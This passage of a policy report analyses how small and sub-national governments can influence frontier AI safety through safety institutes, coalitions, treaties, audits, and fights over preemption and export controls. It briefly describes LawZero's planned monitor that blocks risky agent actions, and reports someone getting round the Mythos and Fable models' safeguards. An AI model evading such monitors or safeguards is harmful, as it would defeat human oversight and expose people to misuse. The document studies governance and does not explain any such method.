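Much of this work is far from frontier safety. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists ten small research grants, two longer collaborations and 13 government-directed projects. The collaborations deal with fake evidence in the justice system and AI models' bias against dialects. The government-directed projects cover deepfake detection and safe robots, but also the risks of autonomous agents and new tests for AI models. The institute also has an agreement with Cohere, the Canadian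 developer, and a C$1 million partnership on alignment with the UK institute. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

When the institute opened, the Canadian government hadn't decided whether to try to test models before release, according to the business news site The Logic. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues in 2026 that the National Research Council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. Canada was therefore still building the ability to test models, which the UK had been doing for years.

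The institute's most notable access came from political pressure. In April 2026, two months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report on them, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. This gave the institute something most governments never get, a way to check whether OpenAI had kept its promises to Ottawa, though reading a company's procedures is not the same as testing its models.

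Canada also gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in June through its national cyber security agency, BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported. About 200 organisations had access under this limited release. It helps Canada defend its networks, but it gives the safety institute no say over how Anthropic tests or releases the model.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published that month by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, promised the institute another C$50 million, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy also promised C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses, McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

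### Mila and LawZero in Quebec

Mila, a research institute in Montreal, grew out of Yoshua Bengio's university laboratory. The Quebec government committed about C$80 million to it over five years in the late 2010s, and the federal government added more. Most of Mila's research isn't about safety.

In 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a nonprofit that Mila helped set up. It launched with about US$30 million, mainly from private donors. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would make predictions but have no goals of its own. When a company's AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

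If LawZero's system works, a developer could add it to its agents without retraining them. No frontier developer has announced that it will. LawZero also has to show that the system can recognise a harmful plan made by a more capable agent, and that it doesn't block so many harmless actions that developers switch it off.

Quebec's money has probably had more effect through people than through any particular method. Bengio helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and Mila trains researchers who go on to work for developers and safety institutes. It's hard to give Quebec much credit for any one decision these people influence, and some graduates will make models more powerful instead of safer.

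### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million for research on privacy and other forms of digital trust, so only part of that money was for AI safety. The government doesn't appear to publish a separate budget or staff count for the institute.

Singapore is better known for its free tools. AI Verify helps companies check their systems against a set of principles, and Project Moonshot lets them run standard tests and simulated attacks on language models. These tools are voluntary, but a 2024 government framework proposed requiring a basic set of safety tests and, later, officially accrediting testers.

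Singapore's most useful speciality may be testing models in different languages. In late 2024 it had people from nine Asian countries test models from Anthropic, Meta and others for stereotypes in their own languages. It has also led joint tests with the UK, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Bias isn't a catastrophic risk, but the same approach could reveal whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English will help in Malay or Tamil. Singapore can find speakers of those languages more easily than a company in San Francisco can, and a developer could use the results to fix the model for users everywhere.

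### CalCompute and Scotland's supercomputer

SB 53 also required California to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A group of 14 academics, worker representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design the cluster, which would preferably be part of the University of California, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

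But this part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it, and by late 2026 there was no public sign that they had. New York has moved faster. In 2024 it committed $275 million to Empire AI, a computing centre shared by its universities. The centre supports many kinds of research, and safety is only a small part of that work.

A public cluster can't train models on the scale that a frontier developer can. A university with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $30 million, would need almost eight years to train a model that reaches SB 53's computing threshold for a frontier model. But the same cluster could test open-weight models very well, and researchers wouldn't need permission from the developer or the White House. The results come too late to stop a release, but they can show defenders what attackers can now do.

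Scotland is well placed for this work. The University of Edinburgh has one of Europe's oldest AI departments, and in 2025 the UK government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer there. Scottish ministers won't control the machine, because the UK government is paying for it, but they could fund researchers who apply to use it. If each researcher cost £125,000 a year, including overheads, £5 million would support 40 for a year.

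### Should small governments leave frontier testing to others?

One view is that small governments should pay for things that benefit everyone but that developers have little reason to provide. These include records of AI incidents, methods for auditing developers, and forecasts of when models will gain dangerous abilities. A good audit method could be useful in every country, while a twelfth institute adds little by running the same test of whether models can help people make biological weapons.

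Such a method could also be used in audits that another government requires. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the auditors will need reliable ways to check, for example, whether model weights are as secure as a company claims. If Scotland funded researchers in Edinburgh who published the best method, an auditor could use it on OpenAI. Scotland would then have affected how a frontier developer protects its models without passing a law or negotiating access.

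Incident records have a similar gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. They found that governments lack ways to connect related incidents that are each too small to report. A few analysts could make these connections without testing any models.

The argument against this funding is that people who never work with frontier models may produce methods that don't suit them. The UK institute could tell OpenAI how its safeguards failed because it had seen non-public details of them. An audit method designed around published documents might miss those flaws. Incident records would also be incomplete, since the most informative near misses happen inside companies that don't have to disclose them.

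Qualified people may also be scarcer than money. If Scotland hired its 40 researchers from the UK institute, the world would have no more safety expertise than before. Scotland would do better to train new researchers and send some to work at the institute, where they could study unreleased models and learn which audit methods find real problems.

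## Do small governments gain weight by acting together?

A government that can't afford testers of its own can share them with other governments. Sharing tests is one of four things that a coalition can do:

- **Align rules**, so that a developer that rejects them loses a large joint market.
- **Share testing**, so that every member learns what the others' experts find.
- **Convene rivals**, such as American and Chinese researchers who might not otherwise meet.
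- **Bargain over inputs or access**, for example by offering chipmaking equipment in return for early use of new models.

### How one defection can sink a coalition

The small country imagined earlier brings a developer $60 million a year in revenue and perhaps $30 million in profit. Suppose ten such countries demand the same model change, which would cost the developer $280 million a year.

| Countries making the demand | Yearly profit lost by leaving them | Yearly cost of the change | Cheapest choice |
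|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $280 million | Leave |
| 9 | $270 million | $280 million | Leave |
| 10 | $300 million | $280 million | Comply |

The coalition succeeds with ten members and fails with nine, so the developer has a strong reason to buy one of them off. If the other nine then dropped the demand because they didn't want to lose the model, the developer would save the full $280 million. It could easily afford to offer the defector a $50 million discount or a new data centre. The defector would still get the safety benefit if the others won, because a change to the model itself protects every country.

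A slightly larger coalition is much harder to break. With twelve members, the developer would have to buy off three. Governments can also agree that a rule takes effect only once enough of them have adopted it, so that no government has to face the developer alone. EU law prevents such deals. Malta, for example, can't exempt a developer from the AI Act in exchange for a data centre.

A foreign government can also pressure members one at a time, which is easier than threatening a group that stays united. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a US Embassy warning that new British rules would burden American companies.

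### Aligning rules

American state legislators have done more than most to coordinate. In 2023 James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, helped start a working group on AI policy that grew to more than 200 legislators from over 45 states. Its early work mostly concerned AI that makes decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado passed a law on that subject in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

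The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share much of their wording, are a better example of alignment. The three states have about 72 million people, roughly a fifth of the US population. But alignment can also lower standards. New York gave up a stricter bill to match California.

A developer can now write one safety framework for all three states, which helps explain why OpenAI supports matching state laws. No public evidence shows that the coordination has changed how any developer tests its models, and two of the three laws aren't yet in force. The joint letter that fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI in August 2026 had no clear effect either.

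Countries are much further apart. Schwab and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. The other 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Governments can agree on a number fairly easily, but vague descriptions leave them little to negotiate over.

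Small countries could avoid this problem by copying California's threshold and asking for the documents that developers already prepare there. This would cost developers almost nothing, so few would leave. The countries would learn little new, but they would gain the right to act if a future California attorney general chose not to.

### Sharing tests

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States and the UK, but also Singapore and Kenya, which could not run a testing programme on the British scale.

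In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They learned that small differences in how teams set up a test could change the result. In the next exercise, they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents.

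This work makes tests more reliable, and a developer would probably rather deal with one joint team than with ten separate ones. But the members chose models that were already public for the first two exercises, so the network didn't need developers to grant it access. No developer appears to have announced a change because of a joint test. OpenAI made fixes after British testing in 2025, but those came from its own agreement with the UK.

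Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the network is "not designed for political action". It recommends that members use the network in a crisis to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams. That would make the network more useful after a serious incident, but it wouldn't give members any power over what a developer does beforehand.

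### Bringing rivals together

In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 AI researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Some worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their report, the Singapore Consensus, sets out research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use.

The report's most useful idea is that competitors can share some safety research without helping each other compete. Aircraft makers, for instance, all benefit from knowing why a plane crashed. But the report's list of research priorities doesn't oblige anyone to do the research, and the developers were already working in all three areas. No developer is known to have changed a practice because of the report.

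The United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their AI systems. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that a technically capable country with ties to both, such as Singapore, South Korea or India, could go beyond hosting meetings and certify those claims or translate between the two countries' rules. This would be valuable if the United States and China ever agreed to limit training. So far neither has given a third country that role, and a certifier would need access to models that both governments regard as national assets.

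The two superpowers can also talk directly. After a summit in May 2026, they said they would reopen official talks on AI safety. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as places for private contacts in case those talks stall. That may be a sensible precaution, since the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November without agreeing on anything significant, according to the Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). The column also calls smaller nations "already dangerously dependent".

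The Forum of Small States, which Singapore founded in 1992, has 108 members, a majority of the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one vote. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook for the group, with advice on skills, infrastructure and governance. The playbook helps governments use AI well but contains no requests or requirements for the companies that train it. The General Assembly couldn't compel those companies to act even if all 108 members voted together.

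### From a September demand to the Paris Call

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Finland and Norway led a joint statement by the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Singapore, Iceland and Estonia (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and convene governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

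No frontier developer signed that statement. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone and omits Japan's Sakana AI.

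According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. xAI does not appear on either list. A promise that burdened the signatories could therefore give an advantage to some of their largest competitors.

The developers' firmest promise was to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than SB 53. Their promise on outside testing was much weaker. They agreed to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. The agreement did not include the word "mandatory", which governments had used in September.

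The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Few such authorities have set any for frontier models, and the phrase, read literally, excludes California. The declaration has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

By early December, no signatory appeared to have announced a new practice because of the Paris Call. So far, the Call is evidence of influence only on what developers sign (level 1). The promise to have a shutdown mechanism could still matter in court. If a developer turned out not to have one, a US attorney general could argue that it had misled the public, as California's attorney general now argues about OpenAI's statements on testing.

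### What else could a coalition bargain for?

Most proposals for middle-power coalitions aim for secure access to AI, and only some would affect safety. Access became a pressing concern in June 2026 because a US order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos model less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended it to institutions in fifteen partner countries. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) concludes from such risks that countries should look for points in the supply chain where others depend on them.

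*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), a Cambridge researcher's essay for the Bennett School, recommends small partnerships in which each member supplies something the others need. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies, for example, make different parts of the optical technology used with advanced AI chips. Such leverage can disappear once a country uses it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea began to develop its own supply. Liu therefore proposes that partners depend on each other about equally, so that each has a reason not to threaten the others. Equal dependence would also make them reluctant to cut off supplies over a safety dispute.

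Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to combine their technology, in addition to the pooled purchasing discussed earlier. The United States might respond by placing new conditions on chip exports or pressuring its military allies. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter addressed to 35 governments. It said that joining Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain group, ruled out "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials had sent the letter.

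Brookings replies that American companies also depend on these countries for memory chips and manufacturing equipment, which gives both sides a reason for restraint. To discourage defection, it proposes limiting access to shared computing to members that keep contributing. This would strengthen the ten-country coalition above, because a member that defected to take the developer's discount would lose that access. But the plan would need several hundred billion dollars, and the EU and its members have so far offered up to €10 billion for large AI computing centres.

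Countries can also act without a permanent bloc. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* leaves each country to choose among specialising, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty and hedging. This flexibility suits countries with different strengths, but it makes joint pressure harder, because a government aligned with Washington can't credibly threaten an American developer. In its later piece on cyber threats, Chatham House warns that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It suggests that countries negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need customers' trust and a stable market.

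Forethought, a research organisation, argues that allied democracies should bargain with the United States, which needs them to compete with China. These democracies probably have some leverage, but a government that offers its help in exchange for access has less left to offer in exchange for safety tests, and its help might speed up the race.

Leicht, who opposes trying to regulate frontier developers from outside, has considered a much more ambitious option in which allied democracies would build a frontier model themselves. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, while Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. The money would be hard to raise because the project has no clear business case. The coalition would also need roughly three million advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States could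 refuse to export. Members could threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory chips in response. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

If small governments jointly owned an AI developer, they would directly control how one frontier model is tested and released. They would also add another competitor to the race and be under pressure to catch up.

### A treaty to restrain superintelligence

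The boldest proposal is a treaty in which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the treaty and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would impose sanctions and then a full embargo. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence, which implies a threat to attack a nuclear-armed country's data centres.

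The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together could just about meet both conditions. Ten countries the size of Singapore would have less than 1% of the world's people, so small countries could join the treaty but couldn't bring it into effect by themselves.

The United States could press members individually to leave, as in the ten-country example. Supporters answer that the treaty could include heavy penalties for leaving, and that governments which feared extinction or permanent domination would be hard to tempt away. That answer depends on first persuading those governments of the danger. Economic pressure could also come too late, because a superpower that believed it was two years from a decisive lead might accept almost any economic loss to get there. Supporters concede this and argue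 for starting early, while milder pressure might still work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) instead starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two governments could restrict most frontier training directly, so their agreement would be far more effective. Until they were willing, however, small governments would have little to do apart from hosting talks and helping to check compliance.

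### What the landmine treaty achieved without the great powers

Small and medium-sized countries have made strict rules without the great powers before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban on antipersonnel landmines. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. Delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the treaty.

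During negotiations on the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay. The other governments refused, and it didn't sign. Russia and China didn't join either. But 122 countries signed in December 1997, and the number of countries producing these mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States is known to have used only one in the following two decades, in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, because the United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992. The United States later sent some to Ukraine.

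The negotiators in Ottawa kept a strict text and accepted that a powerful country would stay out. Macron's approach in Paris brought in several important developers but produced weak language on testing. The Ottawa method might suit rules that small governments can apply themselves, such as a ban on using models in public services until an independent tester has examined them.

The comparison with the landmine treaty is weaker for rules about training AI models. Countries that joined the treaty had mines to destroy, and many had minefields to clear, so it saved lives even though the great powers ignored it. But hardly any small country has a frontier model to give up. Mines were also easy to define and of limited use to a modern army, while the United States and China both see frontier AI as central to their power.

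Even the landmine coalition has lost members. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left since late 2025 because they feared Russia. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its president helped lead the call for control of frontier AI. If governments come to see advanced models as essential to their defence, a coalition to restrain those models could lose members too.

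## Can a central or foreign government take these powers away?

Finland left the landmine treaty by choice, but a government can also lose influence against its will. National governments can override some of the laws of US states, Canadian provinces and Scotland. No outside government can repeal Singapore's laws, but the United States can cut off Singapore's access to American models or put tariffs on its exports.

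### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Even without such a ban, a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. Suppose Congress required developers to report AI incidents to a federal agency and keep them secret from everyone else. A developer couldn't obey that law and also report to California, so California's reporting rule would be invalid.

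Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even if Congress has not acted. The Commerce Clause stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses, or from burdening trade between states far more than the local benefit justifies. The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what a state can force a company to publish.

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, because only Congress can make federal statutes. The president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, and can tell agencies to use powers Congress has already given them. But a judge still has to agree that the state law is invalid.

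### What Congress and the president have tried

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans sought support for similar language that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with such laws. The funding threat is legally doubtful, because a state could argue that Congress never made broadband money depend on AI policy.

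The order doesn't seem to have deterred state legislators. By June they had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and the Illinois audit bill had passed with nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans. As of then, ABC News had found no sign that the White House had withheld money or brought its own lawsuit against a state's AI law.

In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework urging Congress to preempt state laws that didn't fit its approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the most detailed proposal for doing so in June. Their 269-page draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave in place laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said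 in a document that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption.

States would have kept some of their powers under that wording. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive, because it relies on consumer and nuisance law that applies to every business. The wording would probably block a new California law requiring a kill switch or independent tests during training.

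Congress didn't pass the draft. By late September the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats then won both houses and will control them from January 2027.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules but will have to get them past a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses to override. Trump can't get a preemption law without Democratic votes. The obvious bargain is a federal safety law that replaces the state ones. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election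 but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### Colorado's AI law in court

Colorado became the test of whether lawsuits could block state AI laws, which Congress had not done. Its 2024 law didn't address catastrophic risk. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting women.

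xAI sued on 9 April 2026, about twelve weeks before the law was due to take effect. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI said the law would force it to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time it had done so in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that a company required to watch for differences between groups would adjust its system by race or sex, so the law would itself cause discrimination. It also said the law endangered America's position as "the global AI leader" (KUNC, 2026). Colorado could reply that federal employment law has long held employers liable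 for hiring tests that exclude one group without good reason, so many companies already had to check for such differences.

No judge has decided who is right. On 27 April the court approved an agreement between the parties that suspended enforcement:

- Colorado's attorney general may not start a case, or even an investigation, over violations that happen before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling.
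- xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its detailed rules.
- The same terms apply to any replacement law passed in the 2026 session.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to one company.

Colorado replaced its AI Act on 14 May with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law focuses on the outcomes of AI systems rather than the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that it covers systems that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people, and that developers must document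 these systems' intended uses and limitations for the companies that use them. The lawsuit probably added pressure for a narrower law, but Colorado had already postponed the original act, and the governor had asked for changes when he signed it.

Colorado scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October, and by mid-November the court had not ruled on the merits. If the state adopted final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to ask for an injunction, and a decision could take months more. Under the April order, the state couldn't punish violations from that period even if it won. So xAI and the federal government got a long suspension without proving their case. Colorado's existing doubts about its law helped them, since a state that wanted to enforce its law could have refused the deal.

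Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's old law, even though the state had repealed it.

### Would the same arguments work against SB 53?

The equal protection argument wouldn't apply to California's SB 53, which doesn't require developers to compare how their models treat different groups. Without that argument, the Justice Department would also find it harder to join a lawsuit. It had an automatic right to join the Colorado case under a 1964 civil rights law that covers equal protection claims, but it would have no such right in a case about speech or commerce.

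The Commerce Clause is a weak basis for a challenge too. SB 53 treats developers the same whether or not they are based in California. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. A developer would struggle to show that publishing a safety framework is a heavier burden than rebuilding farms to comply with the pork law.

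The First Amendment is a more serious threat. xAI has used it to challenge a different Californian law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block that law while the case continued, in a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. States can regulate commercial speech if the rule directly serves a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. But Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries don't help consumers much.

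xAI appealed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks for an easier test that applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures. It warns that the appeals court's reasoning will shape AI law well beyond this case. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes another brief, which argues that such laws break companies' monopoly on information about how their systems work. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled.

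SB 53 is less like an ingredient label than AB 2013 is, because a developer has to explain how it decides that a risk is too high, which is partly an opinion. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. But whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a question of fact that a company can test. A court could also strike down the duty to publish a framework and leave the whistleblower rules in place, since those regulate conduct.

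It may be too late for a developer to get a court to block SB 53 quickly. In September a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. By then SB 53 had been in force for eight months. xAI, the most litigious developer, seems to have chosen to comply with SB 53. The brief supporting California cites an xAI frontier framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. xAI already had an earlier risk document, so this is level 1 influence, and possibly only a small amount.

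### Is one national rule better?

Complying with different state laws on frontier safety has cost companies little so far, though the usual complaint against state laws is that companies can't follow fifty different ones. If a separate set of documents for each state cost the $5 million assumed earlier, all fifty would cost $250 million, or 1.25% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion. In practice, the three existing laws share much of their text. The complaint would be stronger if states had incompatible requirements or if their laws covered small companies.

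National security is a better argument for federal control, particularly over emergency shutdowns. Requiring developers to publish a framework and report incidents barely slows them down, which weakens Trump's claim that state rules could make America lose its lead over China. But California's newer proposal would let the state order a model to be shut down in an emergency. If a federal agency were using that model to defend its networks, a governor could disable a national defence, so Congress would have good reason to decide who gives such an order.

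The main argument for letting states keep these powers is that there is still no comprehensive federal law to replace theirs. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. That test is sensible, and a ban on state laws with no federal replacement, like the one the Senate rejected, fails it.

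States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident turned out to miss most of the incidents that mattered in 2026. This flaw would have been harder to fix if that definition had been the only one allowed in the United States.

### How state laws shape their replacement

A state law can still matter after Congress displaces it. The June draft has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, it would also require developers to publish frameworks that cover the security of model weights and risks from internal use.

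The draft is tougher than California's law in one respect, its penalties. The maximum is $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general would share in enforcement.

If Congress copies state laws, it doesn't have to invent definitions, and it knows the largest developers can accept the ones it copies. Developers also have an interest in Congress doing this. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" depends on it, and the clauses that let companies follow an equivalent federal standard would make the change easier. The three-year freeze is the danger for safety, because if Congress copied SB 53 with its faults, states couldn't correct them until the freeze expired.

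### Scotland and the UK government

The UK government has more ways to stop a Scottish AI law than Washington has to stop a Californian one:

| | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Strike down a Scottish law that exceeds the Scottish Parliament's powers, for example by dealing with a reserved matter | In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected parts of a Scottish bill on children's rights because they would have limited the UK Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland |
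| UK ministers | Block a bill that would harm the working of UK law on reserved matters | In 2023 they blocked a bill on gender recognition |
| UK Parliament | Pass its own law, even on a devolved subject | The Internal Market Act 2020, which the Scottish Parliament opposed |

The Internal Market Act can leave Scottish laws with little effect without repealing them. If a company may lawfully sell a product in England, it can generally sell it in Scotland without meeting extra Scottish requirements. A Scottish standard for robots with built-in AI might therefore apply only to robots made in Scotland or imported directly into it.

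In 2023 the UK government refused Scotland an exemption from the Act that would have let it include glass bottles in its deposit return scheme. Scottish ministers then postponed the scheme, which was already behind schedule.

The Act would matter less for a chatbot because it treats services differently from goods. Its main licensing rule helps providers already licensed elsewhere in the UK, but England doesn't license AI models. Reserved matters would be the larger obstacle, since they include product safety and consumer protection. A Scottish hospital's purchasing requirements are safer from both the Act and the reserved matters, because they don't restrict selling.

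### Canada's missing federal law

In Canada, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting provincial one, but the country has no general federal AI law. In 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. Critics called it vague, and it died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. No replacement appears to have passed.

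Provinces therefore have more room than they may have later, although the federal power over trade still limits them.

Canada's federal government would also face limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped it from taking over the everyday regulation of securities markets, but accepted that it could address risks to the whole national economy. By the same reasoning, a federal law on catastrophic AI risk would be easier to defend as constitutional than one covering every use of AI. Ontario's rules for AI in its own ministries would probably remain in force under either law.

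In theory, the federal cabinet can also cancel any provincial law within a year of receiving it. It last did so in 1943, and trying to use the power again to cancel an AI law would cause a constitutional fight out of proportion to the issue.

### The 19 days without Fable

Singapore has no such government above it. But in June 2026 it became clear how quickly the United States could remove the models that a small country might want to test or regulate. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the sequence:

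1. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Reports suggested that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards, exposing their hacking abilities.
2. Unable to check users' nationality, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.
3. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for the more specialised Mythos.
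4. On 1 July international access to Fable returned, with tighter safeguards.

Foreign users lost Fable for 19 days. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and government users in allied countries got no warning. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because Anthropic was obeying the law. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

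Lawyers told the two researchers' sources that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than to chips or model weights. Until then, using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export. The government published no criteria for its decision, so other countries can't predict when it might do this again.

The order left every foreign law intact but reduced the bargaining power behind those laws, because a ministry that depends on an American model has a reason not to anger the government that controls access to it. The episode also changed a release (level 3 influence) within hours, which no small government has come close to doing.

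### Tariffs and other trade pressure

The United States can also respond to a foreign rule by doing economic harm to industries unrelated to AI. Canada's tax on large digital companies is the clearest case. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, and Canada announced on 29 June that it would drop the tax.

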